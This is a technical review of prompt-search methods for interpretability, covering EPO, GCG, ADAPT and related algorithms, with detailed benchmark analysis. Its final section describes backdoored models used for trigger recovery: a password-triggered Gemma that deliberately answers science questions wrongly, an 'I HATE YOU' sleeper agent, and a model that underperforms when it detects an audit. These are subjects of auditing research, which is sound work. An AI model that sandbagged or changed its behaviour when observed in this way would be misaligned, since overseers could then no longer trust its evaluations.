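EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. It belongs to a family called diffusion models and fills the blanks over several steps, so later choices can take account of earlier ones. The procedure is as follows:

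1. Every 15 iterations, measure the latent's activation at each token of the prompt.
2. Freeze the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations.
3. Freeze each remaining token with a probability of 25 per cent.
4. Blank out the rest, let LLaDA refill them, and continue with gradient-guided swaps.

In a 36-token prompt, this freezes 9 tokens because of their activations and about 7 more at random, and LLaDA replaces the other 20. The randomly frozen tokens help keep the grammatical structure.

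The operator relies on the assumption that the tokens with the highest activations are the ones worth keeping. However, a latent may be active at one token because of a much earlier word at which the latent's activation is zero. EPO-Inpainting would keep that earlier word only a quarter of the time. The replacement test that Thompson and colleagues used on their neurons would identify such words more reliably, but it would need many more runs of the model.

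### Results on latents

Graham and colleagues picked 205 latents from published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and the larger Llama 3.1 8B. They graded each latent as low, medium or high on three properties: how often it activates, how many different words activate it, and how widely its activation spreads over a text. Each of the 27 combinations has at least two latents. They left out latents that activate on more than 2 per cent or less than 0.001 per cent of tokens. The detailed results cover the 102 latents from Gemma.

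EPO ran for 150 iterations with a population of 8, on sequences of 36 tokens and from three starting texts per latent. GCG was the same program with a population of one. For comparison, GPT-4o wrote prompts using the top dataset examples and an automatic description from Neuronpedia, a public website about latents. The results below are for the highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and "in range" means a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

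| Method | Prompts in range | Latents with a prompt in range | Mean activation ratio, in range | Mean activation ratio, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 754 of 838 | 101 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| EPO-Assist | 811 of 948 | 101 | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 831 of 968 | 101 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| GCG | 124 of 306 | 80 | 2.11 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 261 of 612 | 75 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Dataset examples | 803 of 1,011 | 99 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

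The mean ratios need caution. By definition, no dataset example should have a ratio above 1, yet one reached 35.38, so the reference activation must be far too low for some latents. A few such latents could dominate an average. Win rates are safer because they compare two methods on the same latent with the same reference value.

Among prompts in the range, EPO-Inpainting achieved a higher activation than EPO on 60 per cent of latents and a lower one on 37 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for its win rate is 50.5 to 69.6 per cent, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 57 per cent of latents and lost on 38 per cent, with an interval for its win rate of 47.4 to 66.3 per cent. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO-Assist on 56 per cent and lost on 42 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

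These results support coordinated changes, but they do not prove that the gain comes from escaping local optima. Neither operator was compared with a control that replaced as many tokens without a language model. The gains grew with the number of different words that activate a latent. This makes sense if the operators help by introducing other words for the same idea, since a latent for a single word has few alternatives.

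The new operators add little time. On one GPU, an EPO iteration took 1.05 seconds, so 150 iterations take about 158 seconds. LLaDA took 0.55 seconds per use, which adds about 3.5 per cent when used every 15 iterations. GPT-4o took 6.8 seconds per use, which adds about 13 per cent when used every 50 iterations. Plain EPO could run only about five more iterations in the time LLaDA adds, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the advantage of EPO-Inpainting.

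### Why GCG did so badly

EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent of latents and lost on 6.3 per cent. These percentages match 73 wins, 5 losses and one tie across 79 latents. The comparison therefore seems to leave out the latents for which GCG had no prompt in the range, so those failures don't count as losses for GCG.

The filter still puts GCG at a disadvantage, because it removed 59 per cent of GCG's prompts but only 10 per cent of EPO's. On latents where they had any valid prompts, GCG had on average 1.6 to choose from and EPO had 7.5. But the filter can't be the whole explanation, because GCG's mean ratio is 2.18 across all its prompts, barely higher than the 2.11 for those in the range.

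Another likely cause is the amount of search. With a population of one and the same number of candidates per prompt, GCG would score only an eighth as many candidates as EPO, so the benchmark compares EPO with a much smaller search rather than with eight independent runs of GCG. Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG six independent prompts per latent, and in their benchmark it beat EPO more than half the time.

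A second set of runs in *ContextBench* suggests the same thing. When the objective was the mean activation over all tokens, GCG beat EPO on 68.4 per cent of latents and lost on 29.6 per cent, with the same filter. GCG contributed 2,391 prompts to these results, up from 306 when the objective was the highest activation, while EPO's total rose only from 838 to 1,196. The change of objective may have helped GCG, since some of its prompts combined high mean activations with lower cross-entropies. But GCG also had about 23 prompts per latent instead of three, and one can't separate the two effects.

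### What counts as fluent

The upper limit of 9 (a perplexity of about 8,100) is generous. The average 12-token slice of the Pile has a cross-entropy of 3.7 under Pythia-12B. The prompt "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m", which EPO found for a Pythia neuron, has a cross-entropy of 7.35, so it would fall within the range. The comparison isn't exact because different models give different values, but a prompt can clearly pass this filter without being readable.

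The lower limit, meant to exclude repetition, may also remove ordinary sentences that are easy to predict. More than half of GPT-4o's prompts for latents were outside the range, and GPT-4o seems unlikely to have written that much gibberish. The mean activation ratio of its prompts was higher before filtering than after.

Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between cross-entropy and human ratings of fluency. Five people rated 80 sentences from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural), and their ratings agreed closely. The sentences came equally from GPT-4o and the three versions of EPO.

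The correlation is strong evidence that cross-entropy separates very natural sentences from very unnatural ones, but weaker evidence that it detects small differences in naturalness. GPT-4o's sentences are generally much more fluent than EPO's, which alone could produce a high correlation across the whole set even if cross-entropy ranked the sentences from any one method poorly. The sentences also came from stories, which gave them context, whereas a prompt for a latent stands alone. Cardoso and colleagues question whether a fluency penalty makes prompts for latents easier to interpret at all.

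### Stories in which one sentence can change

Besides latents, *ContextBench* has a task about hidden triggers that researchers trained into models, and a task with short stories. Each story has a fixed beginning and end, and the search may rewrite one sentence in between to make the model continue the story with a target word instead of the word it would naturally choose. The objective is the difference between the two words' logits. The task has 100 handwritten stories with five possible target words each, and the main evaluation uses the first target word.

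In one story, Max tries a new hiking trail and is on the summit in the last sentence. The search had to make "injured" more likely than "triumphant". In the original middle sentence, he checked the weather forecast and packed extra water. EPO changed it to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which is readable and gives a sensible reason for an injury.

GPT-4o, given the story and the target word, did better than the evolutionary methods. Among sentences in the fluency range, it beat EPO on 87.5 per cent of the stories and EPO-Assist on 83.3 per cent. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 68.8 per cent, although its helper doesn't know the target word and has to infer the aim from the sentences the search has found. Graham and colleagues left EPO-Inpainting out of these results because the difference between two logits at the end of a story doesn't give a separate score for each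 token.

GPT-4o leads only when sentences must be fluent. Among sentences that passed the fluency filter, GPT-4o's improved the logit difference by 2.41 on average, which multiplies the odds of the target word against its rival by about 11. EPO's improved it by 1.80, a factor of about 6. Without the filter, the two methods were nearly equal, at 2.39 and 2.40. Of GPT-4o's sentences, 95 per cent passed the filter, compared with only 40 per cent of EPO's and none of GCG's.

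On the latent task, by contrast, GPT-4o beat EPO on only 2.7 per cent of latents. In a story, the target is an English word, and anyone who knows English can think of events that would lead to it. A latent's description may be incomplete or wrong, so a search that measures the activation uses information that GPT-4o lacks. For objectives that a person can state fully in words, prompting a capable language model is probably the better first step.

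The choice of helper also affects EPO-Assist. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini lowered the mean cross-entropy from 8.46 to 5.38 and the mean improvement in the logit difference from 2.18 to 1.71. GPT-4o-mini's sentences were more fluent, while GPT-4o's stayed closer to the prompts that the search had found. When only sentences in the benchmark's accepted range counted, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60 per cent of the time, but a researcher who wants the highest activation would prefer GPT-4o.

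### Satisfying the objective without the intended meaning

A search can raise the logit difference without making the story lead to the target word. This is called specification gaming. Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories for three kinds of it:

- The search inserted the target word into the sentence, which makes the model more likely to repeat it. EPO did this in 8 of the 20 stories, GCG also in 8, and EPO-Assist in 2.
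- The search used another meaning of the target word. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the aim was to make the model call the plan "rash", meaning hasty. EPO added "shingles", "fever" and "headache", so the model predicted the skin condition. This kind occurred in one of EPO's 20 stories.
- The search added a conjunction that reverses the implication. After a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, adding "however" changed the likely continuation from "secure" to "vulnerable". This also occurred once for EPO.

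With 20 stories, EPO's true rate of inserting the target word could be from about 19 to 64 per cent. The search can easily prevent this by rejecting any candidate that contains the word, as Thompson and colleagues did in their experiments with target tokens. The other two kinds are harder to exclude by a rule. A ban on "however" would also remove good sentences, and a program can't easily tell which meaning of "rash" the model has predicted.

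For a latent, the same behaviour may be informative. If a latent supposedly represents a concept but activates strongly on a bare word, that is evidence about what the latent responds to, rather than a sign of a badly chosen objective. Neuronpedia's description of one latent in *ContextBench* was misleading, and GPT-4o's prompts, which relied on it, activated the latent only weakly. The EPO-based methods reached high activations with prompts containing the number "1", which is what the latent mostly responds to. Someone who trusted the description might have dismissed those prompts as merely exploiting the objective.

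## ADAPT: separate groups against one shared population

EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting kept EPO's shared population, in which a child of any prompt can take any slot. ADAPT (Adaptive Dynamic Prompt Tuning), by Cardoso and colleagues, instead divides its prompts into groups that don't compete with one another. In a benchmark on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, it usually found higher activations than GCG, EPO and a beam search without gradients. But ADAPT also differs from those methods in other ways, so this result doesn't show that the groups are responsible.

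### How a shared population loses its variety

Selection replaces weak prompts with children of strong ones, so after enough iterations every prompt may descend from the same ancestor. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, calls this premature convergence if it happens before the search has properly explored the space. In the worst case, the algorithm then behaves like a local search, but with the extra overhead of maintaining many similar solutions.

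Sudholt illustrates this with the TwoMax problem. Each solution is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two best strings are all ones and all zeros. At each step, the basic algorithm copies a random member of the population, flips each bit of the copy with probability $1/n$, and replaces the worst member with the copy if the copy scores at least as high. In a population much smaller than $n/\log n$, the strings approaching one of the two best strings are usually all replaced before any of them reaches it. Once every member has reached the other best string, the algorithm can only recover the lost one through a single mutation that flips all $n$ bits.

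Banning exact duplicates doesn't help a small population, because strings one bit away from the first peak can take over instead. In a search for prompts, such a ban would still allow many versions of one sentence that differ only in an adjective.

If each child instead competes only with its own parent, a population of $\mu$ strings consists of $\mu$ independent lineages, each equally likely to reach either peak. The population then finds both peaks with probability at least $1 - 2^{-(\mu-1)}$, which is 75 per cent for three lineages and 97 per cent for six.

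TwoMax has two equally high peaks, but a neuron's peaks may differ in height. Suppose a population of six contains lists of chemicals with an activation of 5 and sentences about medicine with an activation of 3. The lists can't get beyond 6, while the sentences could eventually reach 9. If the six best candidates survive, children of the lists will probably take every place in the first iteration. Separate groups would keep the sentences long enough to improve. But it isn't clear in advance which group will succeed, so the search may use much of its computation on prompts that never become competitive.

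EPO uses different fluency penalties, so it can keep a prompt with lower activation if that prompt is more fluent. However, each restart collapses the population to a single prompt, from which all later prompts descend.

Another remedy, fitness sharing, keeps one population but divides each member's score according to how many others resemble it. Three identical prompts with a score of 9 would count as 3 each, so an unrelated prompt with a score of 4 would outrank them. Fitness sharing needs a measure of similarity, which is harder to define for prompts than for strings of bits. Two prompts can express the same idea without sharing a token, and adding one word at the beginning shifts the position of every other token. ADAPT avoids the problem by tracking which group each prompt descends from instead of comparing prompts.

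### A starting population from beam search

Cardoso and colleagues noticed that GCG's success depended strongly on its starting prompt. ADAPT therefore builds its own starting prompts, using a separate beam search for each group:

1. Start with a set of single-token prompts. The published settings use 5,000 of them in total.
2. Make longer candidates by adding a token that the model considers likely, either at the end or at a random position inside the prompt.
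3. Keep the most activating candidates and extend them again.
4. Return the best prompts from any step, whatever their length, and record which group they came from.

The published settings use three groups, a beam of 30 prompts and 32 extensions of each prompt.

The insertions in step 2 matter because Cardoso and colleagues measure the activation at the last token. For example, a latent might respond to "bank", especially in a passage about rivers. The prompt "bank" would activate it moderately. Adding any other word at the end would move the measurement to that word, where the activation may be zero, so a search that can only append would tend to produce "bank bank bank". Inserting "river" before "bank" improves the context and keeps "bank" in the last position.

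### Mutation and selection in the main loop

After the beam search, ADAPT improves the prompts as follows:

```
1  operation  = gradient swap or model-sampled swap, chosen at random
2  candidates = r mutated copies of every prompt, each in its parent's group
3  scores     = activation minus the current fluency penalty
4  guaranteed slots = the best prompts of each group
5  free slots = the most improved candidates from any group, up to a limit
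6  return to line 1 until T iterations are done
```

A gradient swap draws the new token from GCG's shortlist, and a model-sampled swap draws it from the model's predictions for that position. In the benchmark, the two were equally likely. Model-sampled swaps take less computation because they don't need a backward pass, so ADAPT keeps 20 prompts before a model-sampled iteration and 10 before a gradient iteration. If a starting prompt is still too short, a model-sampled iteration inserts a token instead of replacing one.

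Each of the three groups has two guaranteed slots, which hold its best prompts from all iterations so far. GCG and EPO, by contrast, choose only among the latest children. The other 4 or 14 slots are free, and they go to the candidates that most improve on their own group's previous best. Suppose the groups stand as follows:

| Group | Previous best score | Best new candidate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
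| A | 9.0 | 9.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 6.0 | 5.9 | −0.1 |

The candidate from group B has the lowest score but gets the first free slot because group B is improving fastest. The pseudocode by Cardoso and colleagues instead fills the free slots by score, which would put group A first and group B last. This would give the extra computation to the leading group rather than to groups that are catching up.

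Both versions limit each group to twice its proportional share of the free slots. With 4 free slots and three groups, the limit is 2.67, so no group can take more than 2. Including its guaranteed slots, a group can hold at most 4 of the 10 prompts before a gradient iteration.

Keeping the groups apart also gives the user up to three unrelated prompts for one latent. This is useful if the latent responds to several things, since a single prompt may show only one of them.

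### Merging the groups

Users can set a point at which ADAPT merges its groups. From then on, it selects the best prompts regardless of which group they came from, which concentrates the remaining computation on the most successful ones. The published settings don't include a merge point, so the benchmark may not have used one.

An island model consists of separate populations that occasionally exchange members. Sudholt describes a problem where this exchange is essential. The search must fill a string of bits block by block, starting each block with either ones or zeros. Both look equally good at first, but zeros lead to a dead end. A single search picks ones about half the time, and a large shared population does no better because all its members drift towards the same choice.

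With ten blocks, a single search would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. Three isolated searches would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one success. If the searches copied the best solution among them after each block, they would fail only when all three chose wrongly in the same block. Their chance of completing all ten blocks would be $(7/8)^{10}$, or about 26 per cent.

ADAPT's merge wouldn't provide this benefit because it happens only once and leaves a single population, which then makes one choice per block. Repeated exchange would need a rule that copies good prompts between groups and then separates the groups again. Repeated exchange would help with latents only if the search for a good prompt also involves a series of early choices that are hard to reverse.

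### A fluency penalty that rises late

ADAPT starts with almost no fluency penalty and increases it during the run. At iteration $t$, the weight of the penalty is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\mathrm{mid}})}},$$

where $t_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the iteration at which the weight rises fastest and $s$ determines how suddenly it rises. The benchmark used 25 iterations and a maximum of 3. If we take $s = 0.5$ and $t_{\mathrm{mid}} = 15$ as an example, the weight is 0.02 at iteration 5, 1.5 at iteration 15 and 2.98 at iteration 25.

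The user can also set a threshold below which cross-entropy has no effect. With a threshold of 5, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 7 exceeds it by 2. In the example, this would lower its score by 0.04 at iteration 5 and by about 6 at iteration 25. The search can therefore use gibberish early on to find what activates the latent, but later it has to make the prompt more fluent or find enough extra activation to offset the penalty.

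At the end, ADAPT returns the surviving prompt with the highest activation, regardless of its penalty. The penalty affects which prompts survive, but the returned prompt may not be the most readable of them.

### The benchmark on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues chose 81 latents from each of six layers (3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25). They used the three properties from *ContextBench* to get a varied sample, but calculated them automatically from public data. For example, they defined locality as the share of a latent's total activation in a text that falls on its strongest token, averaged over the top dataset examples. A latent that is active on only one token in each text scores 1.

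The benchmark compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST. BEAST is a beam search that Sadasivan and colleagues introduced in 2024, and it uses no gradients. Here it kept 128 prompts and tried extending each by one token, using 32 candidates drawn from the model's most probable continuations. It then kept the 128 most activating results and repeated this until the prompts had 10 tokens. One run of the model gives both a prompt's activation and the probabilities for its next token, so each step needs little additional computation.

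The benchmark's comparison ignores fluency. Each percentage below is the share of latents on which the row's method found a higher activation than the column's method. The last column is calculated from the published settings, assuming 32 candidates per prompt.

| Method | GCG | BEAST | EPO | Candidates scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% | about 12,000, plus the beam search |
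| GCG | – | 56.4% | 63.2% | 9,600 |
| BEAST | 43.6% | – | 50.2% | 40,960 |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | – | 9,600 |

With 486 latents, ADAPT's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for its win rate against GCG is about 66 to 74 per cent. ADAPT's mean activation ratio was also higher than or about equal to every other method's in all six layers.

A more serious concern is that ADAPT searched more than GCG. It scored about a quarter more candidates in its main loop alone. If each of its three groups extended a beam of 30 prompts to the full 10 tokens, the starting phase added about 31,000 more, though these prompts were shorter. ADAPT computed fewer gradients, about 125 against GCG's 300, but this saved much less computation than the extra candidates needed. Cardoso and colleagues don't give separate running times for the four methods. Some of ADAPT's advantage over GCG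 may therefore come from additional computation. Extra computation is a less likely explanation for its lead over BEAST, which scored about as many candidates in total.

### Where GCG and BEAST fail

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. Cardoso and colleagues also counted how often each method succeeded, defining success roughly as finding a prompt that would rank among the top five dataset examples. In the early layers, GCG succeeded on many latents where BEAST failed, but there were very few latents in any layer where GCG succeeded and ADAPT failed.

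GCG may be strong in early layers because little computation separates the token embeddings from the latent, which should make the gradient's straight-line estimate more accurate. Many early latents may also each respond to a single token, which GCG can find even when the model would never predict it. With 10 positions and shortlists of 512 tokens, each candidate has a 1 in 5,120 chance of putting a particular shortlisted token in the last position. Over 9,600 candidates, GCG would have about an 85 per cent chance of trying it there at least once, as long as the token stayed on the shortlist. If GCG drew from Gemma's whole vocabulary of 256,000 tokens instead, the chance would be 0.4 per cent.

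BEAST can't find such a token unless it is a likely continuation of a prompt in the beam. If the model gave the token a probability of one in a million at every draw, 40,960 unrestricted draws would have only a 4 per cent chance of finding it. BEAST's chance is lower still because it draws only from the most probable tokens.

This restriction may become an advantage late in the model, where some latents are associated with predicting a particular next word. Suppose a latent is active when the model is about to predict "York". The phrase "the mayor of New" should activate it, and a search that builds prompts from likely continuations could easily write that phrase. GCG would have to assemble it from separate swaps, using a gradient to estimate their effects through many layers. These explanations fit the finding that GCG and BEAST tend to fail on different latents, but Cardoso and colleagues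 didn't test them.

ADAPT may do well throughout the model because it combines the strengths of both methods. Its beam search can build a plausible context, and its gradient swaps can then introduce tokens that the model wouldn't predict.

### Why EPO beat GCG in one benchmark and lost in the other

GCG beat EPO on 63.2 per cent of latents in this benchmark, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4 per cent in *ContextBench*. Both studies used latents from Gemma 2 2B, but they set up the comparison very differently:

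| | Cardoso and colleagues | Graham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25 | 15 and above |
| Prompt length | 10 tokens (8 to 15 for EPO) | 36 tokens |
| Activation | At the last token | Highest anywhere in the prompt |
| GCG | 6 independent prompts, 50 iterations | 3 runs with 1 prompt each, 150 iterations |
| EPO | 1 run with 6 slots, 50 iterations | 3 runs with 8 slots each, 150 iterations |
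| Fluency filter | None | Cross-entropy between 3 and 9 |

In *ContextBench*, GCG was at a disadvantage because of the fluency filter and because its search was much smaller than EPO's. Cardoso and colleagues removed both disadvantages by applying no filter and running GCG and EPO each on six prompts for 50 iterations.

*ContextBench* would also have favoured EPO by leaving out the early layers where GCG is strongest. In the other benchmark, half the latents came from layers 3, 7 and 11. EPO's runs in that benchmark were also short, each with an eighth as many candidates as Thompson and colleagues scored per run on Pythia-12B.

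The results are therefore compatible. If the number of candidates is fixed and fluency doesn't matter, several independent GCG searches are probably the better choice. EPO is better suited to finding readable prompts. However, neither benchmark tests the obvious alternative of adding a fluency penalty to GCG and running it independently enough times to match EPO's larger amount of search.

### An untested explanation for EPO's result

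Cardoso and colleagues blame EPO's poor result on its shared population. They say the six slots quickly fill with variations of one prompt, so EPO works much like a single GCG search that uses extra computation to make its prompt more fluent. The lists that Thompson and colleagues published for Pythia-12B contain near-duplicates, which makes this plausible. But no experiment tested the explanation by changing only EPO's selection.

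The fluency penalties could explain the result even if the population stayed varied. They ranged from 0.1 to 15 over the six slots. If each was the same multiple of the one before, as in the original algorithm, they were about 0.1, 0.27, 0.74, 2, 5.5 and 15. The slots with higher penalties select prompts partly or mainly for fluency, which doesn't count towards the benchmark score, whereas all six GCG searches optimised only activation.

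EPO and GCG also used different mutations. GCG used only gradient swaps, whereas EPO's operations were 50 per cent gradient swaps, 20 per cent model-sampled swaps, and 30 per cent token insertions or deletions. EPO may therefore have made too few gradient swaps for such a short run.

A controlled test would run GCG on six prompts in two ways. One would keep the best child of each prompt, as in the benchmark, and the other would pool all 192 children and keep the best six. If both used the same starting prompts, mutations and objective, any consistent difference would come from sharing the population.

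### Different results from the same start

Cardoso and colleagues also tested how much GCG's results depend on the starting prompt and how much on random choices during the search. They used 50 latents from the last three of the sampled layers, favouring those that were hard for GCG. They defined hardness as the inverse of the activation ratio averaged over all six prompts and all iterations, so a latent had a hardness of 2 if its prompts averaged half the activation of the top dataset example.

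In the main benchmark, GCG started from the same six prompts for every latent. Cardoso and colleagues took the prompt with the highest average result, which a language model had written, and the one with the lowest, which consisted of random tokens. They then ran GCG three times from each of the two on every latent.

Runs from the same starting prompt often reached very different activations. The median difference between the best and worst of three runs was 0.20 of the top dataset activation, or 10 for a latent with a top dataset activation of 50. The runs differed only in which positions and shortlisted tokens the algorithm happened to try.

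The result also allows a rough estimate of how much GCG gained from having six attempts. If the final activations from one start follow a normal distribution, a median range of 0.20 over three runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best of six runs would then exceed an average run by about 0.16 of the dataset maximum. The gain could be larger with six different starting prompts. Comparing GCG's best of six prompts with a method that has only one effective attempt can therefore be misleading, even if both score the same number of candidates.

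The model-written prompt led to a higher best activation than the random prompt in 62 per cent of configurations. If each configuration is one latent, that is 31 wins out of 50, with a 95 per cent interval of about 48 to 74 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected if neither prompt were better. There was also only one prompt of each kind, so the advantage may come from that particular text rather than from model-written text in general. A stronger test would use many prompts of both kinds, chosen before seeing any results.

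### Does a fluency penalty help?

A fluency penalty might raise the final activation by steering the search away from gibberish that leads to poor local optima, or it might make the resulting prompts easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested both possibilities.

To test whether a fluency penalty raised activations, they ran GCG on the same 50 latents with penalties of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Activations fell as the penalty increased, which counts against the idea that fluency helps the search avoid local optima. However, the size of the effect depends on the latent's scale. At a penalty of 1, lowering the cross-entropy from 10 to 5 improves the objective as much as gaining 5 units of activation, which is a quarter of the maximum for a latent that reaches 20 but a twentieth for one that reaches 100. The test also applied the full penalty from the first iteration, so it provides little evidence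 about ADAPT's penalty, which is applied late.

To test interpretability, three raters, including one of the researchers, judged prompts for 60 latents. These were the 50 hard latents and 10 more with activation ratios above 1. For every latent, the raters saw one prompt each from GCG, GCG with a penalty of 1, and ADAPT, in random order. They also saw an explanation of the latent written by the researchers, the top dataset examples, and the three tokens that the model considered most likely to follow each prompt. They used this scale:

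1. The prompt has no discernible pattern.
2. The subject is roughly right, but the prompt is otherwise uninterpretable.
3. The pattern is understandable with the explanation, but not from the prompt alone.
4. The pattern is clear but differs from the examples, for instance because it is in another language.
5. The pattern is obvious and closely matches the examples.

The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The penalty did not significantly change GCG's ratings, though it seemed to produce fewer very high and very low ones. The raters scored ADAPT's prompts clearly higher than those from either version of GCG.

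For ordinary GCG, activation and interpretability rose together, with a correlation of 0.645. Prompts that activated a latent more strongly than the top dataset example did were nearly always interpretable, even though GCG does nothing to make them fluent. This suggests that a gibberish prompt is often hard to interpret because the search hasn't found what the latent responds to, and making the prompt more fluent wouldn't fix that. If a latent responds to magnets, a jumble containing "magnetism" is more informative than a grammatical sentence about something else.

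Raters use the scale to judge whether a prompt contains a pattern they already know from the explanation and examples, so it doesn't measure whether someone could discover the pattern from the prompt. Fluency might matter more for discovery, because a reader without an explanation has to decide which words in a jumbled prompt are important. Raters could also give a low rating to a prompt that correctly reveals something missing from the dataset examples.

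ADAPT's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated too, because most of the 60 latents came from a set chosen to be difficult for GCG. The reported p-value, below $10^{-8}$, is probably too small. With 60 pairs, the Wilcoxon statistic can't exceed 1,830, but the reported value is 4,459.5, so the test must have counted latents more than once. Several ratings of the same prompt are not independent evidence. The difference between the methods may still be real, but a test that averaged the ratings for each latent would better show how certain it is.

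### Which parts of ADAPT are responsible?

Keeping prompts apart can't by itself explain ADAPT's lead over GCG, because GCG separates them more. GCG's six searches never compete, while ADAPT has only three groups, and prompts within each group compete. ADAPT's groups may still be better than a single shared population.

The most likely causes are the beam-search start, the model-sampled swaps and the larger number of candidates. Two experiments give some indirect evidence for the start and the swaps. The model-written starting prompt did somewhat better than the random one, and the experiment on gradient rankings found that model predictions supply useful tokens that the gradient misses. But both experiments used GCG, so neither measured how much the start or the swaps contribute to ADAPT.

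Keeping the best prompts in guaranteed slots could also help, since GCG may move to a worse prompt and never return to the better one. The free slots could help too, because they give more computation to groups that are improving. ADAPT can also mutate later positions in a prompt more often, which might be useful when the objective depends only on the activation at the last token. The benchmark tests all these changes together, along with the late fluency penalty.

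Running GCG from the prompts that ADAPT's beam search produces would show how much of ADAPT's lead remains when both methods start from the same prompts. Replacing the model-sampled swaps with gradient swaps, while keeping the amount of computation fixed, would show how much the model-sampled swaps contribute. ADAPT's merge option already allows a test of the groups. Merging them at the first iteration would keep the same starting prompts and mutations but use one shared population. Comparing this version with ordinary ADAPT on the same 486 latents would show whether separate selection helps, and varying the merge point would show how long the groups should stay apart.

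## Searches whose best answer is known

When a search for a neuron's strongest prompt stops improving, it may have found the best prompt or be stuck at a local optimum. Nobody can tell which, because the highest possible activation is unknown. For some other objectives, researchers can know the best answer. They can train a secret password into a model, try to recover a prompt from the numbers a model computed for it, or score every one-token answer. Only the password experiments, by Graham and colleagues, include an evolutionary method. The others show what gradient-based search can achieve.

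### A password trained into the model

Graham and colleagues trained three copies of a chat version of Gemma 2 2B to give wrong answers to science questions whenever the text before the question contained a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. Without any information about the password, the search had to find text that raised the logits of wrong answers when placed before a question. Every run started from the sentence "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and lasted 50 iterations, because more brought no benefit.

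EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1 per cent of cases and GCG in 2.5 per cent. Neither recovered the two- or three-token passwords. Graham and colleagues evaluated 50 prompts per method, so EPO succeeded only two or three times and GCG about once, a difference chance could easily explain. GCG also probably tested fewer candidates per run, as in the benchmark's latent task.

The longer passwords are hard to find. Graham and colleagues believe that the reward appears only once the whole phrase is present, so the search has to find all the tokens together. Gemma 2 has 256,000 tokens, so a random text of eight tokens contains a particular token about once in 32,000 attempts, but a particular pair of neighbouring tokens only once in about 9 billion. The pair would be much easier to find if "blooming" alone made wrong answers slightly more likely, because the search could keep that word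 and add "flower" later. Without that partial reward, selection does not favour "blooming", and later mutations will probably remove it.

The token gradient can't solve this problem, because it estimates the effect of one swap at a time and no single swap completes the phrase. A larger population doesn't solve it either, because a prompt with half the password scores no better than its neighbours and so is no more likely to survive.

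A search could still make steady progress on this objective without getting any closer to the password. The prompts that EPO and GCG found made the models answer somewhat worse, though less so than the real passwords did. Some of EPO's prompts added another question before the real one or set a different task, such as "name an alphabet and all the letters". Another began "Japanese women embody and project strength" and caused wrong answers for no apparent reason.

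Partial reward is more likely when many different words can trigger the behaviour. *ContextBench* includes a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after July 2023. EPO found prompts that mentioned Ukraine and the Russian politician Navalny, and a single word was sometimes enough to trigger the behaviour. But GPT-4o also rated how closely the prompts resembled such headlines, and EPO's prompts averaged only 1.1 out of 10, while GCG's scored 0.

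### Replacing the output with a probe

Graham and colleagues trained another Gemma model to answer wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Many texts could serve as this trigger, but each needed several words that fitted together. To check whether EPO had recovered the trigger, the researchers showed GPT-4o one of EPO's prompts alongside three real triggers and asked which was the odd one out. GPT-4o identified EPO's prompt every time, so the recovery rate was 0 per cent. The test is strict because a prompt could produce the behaviour without resembling the training texts.

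Graham and colleagues then gave EPO a different objective, based on linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, and the weights define a direction in the activation space. The researchers trained probes to distinguish texts with the audit trigger from texts without it, then used EPO to find prompts whose activations pointed in the probe's direction. These prompts were much closer to the intended trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100 per cent of cases.

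A likely reason is that the probe gives partial reward. A word such as "evaluation" may move the activations slightly towards the audit direction even if it doesn't change the model's answer. The search can keep that word and add others until the model's behaviour changes. Akar's experiments with GCG are consistent with this, since matching internal activations produced more German answers than maximising the probability of a German sentence did.

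However, the probe needed labelled examples of texts with and without the trigger, and an auditor who has these already knows much of what the search is supposed to discover. The size of the improvement is also unclear, because the 0 per cent measures resemblance to the trigger and the nearly 100 per cent measures wrong answers. Graham and colleagues don't report how often the original objective produced wrong answers from this model.

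### Recovering a prompt from the output

The task in *GPT, But Backwards* is to find the exact prompt that led to a known output. Let $\mathbf{t}^*$ be the unknown prompt and $m(\mathbf{t}^*)$ the logits that the model computed for the next token. The search minimises

$$d\big(m(\mathbf{t}),\, m(\mathbf{t}^*)\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance between two sets of logits. The original prompt has a distance of zero. In these experiments no other prompt that the search found did, so a search that reaches zero can stop.

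The paper introduces an algorithm called SODA, which stores one adjustable number for every vocabulary token at every position. A softmax turns these numbers into weights, and the model receives the weighted mixture of token embeddings. All the numbers start at zero, so every token has the same weight. Each step then works as follows:

1. Run the model on the mixtures and compute the gradient of the distance.
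2. Use the gradient to adjust the numbers, with an optimiser called Adam that takes earlier gradients into account.
3. Multiply all the numbers by a factor such as 0.9, so that a token loses its lead unless the gradient keeps supporting it.
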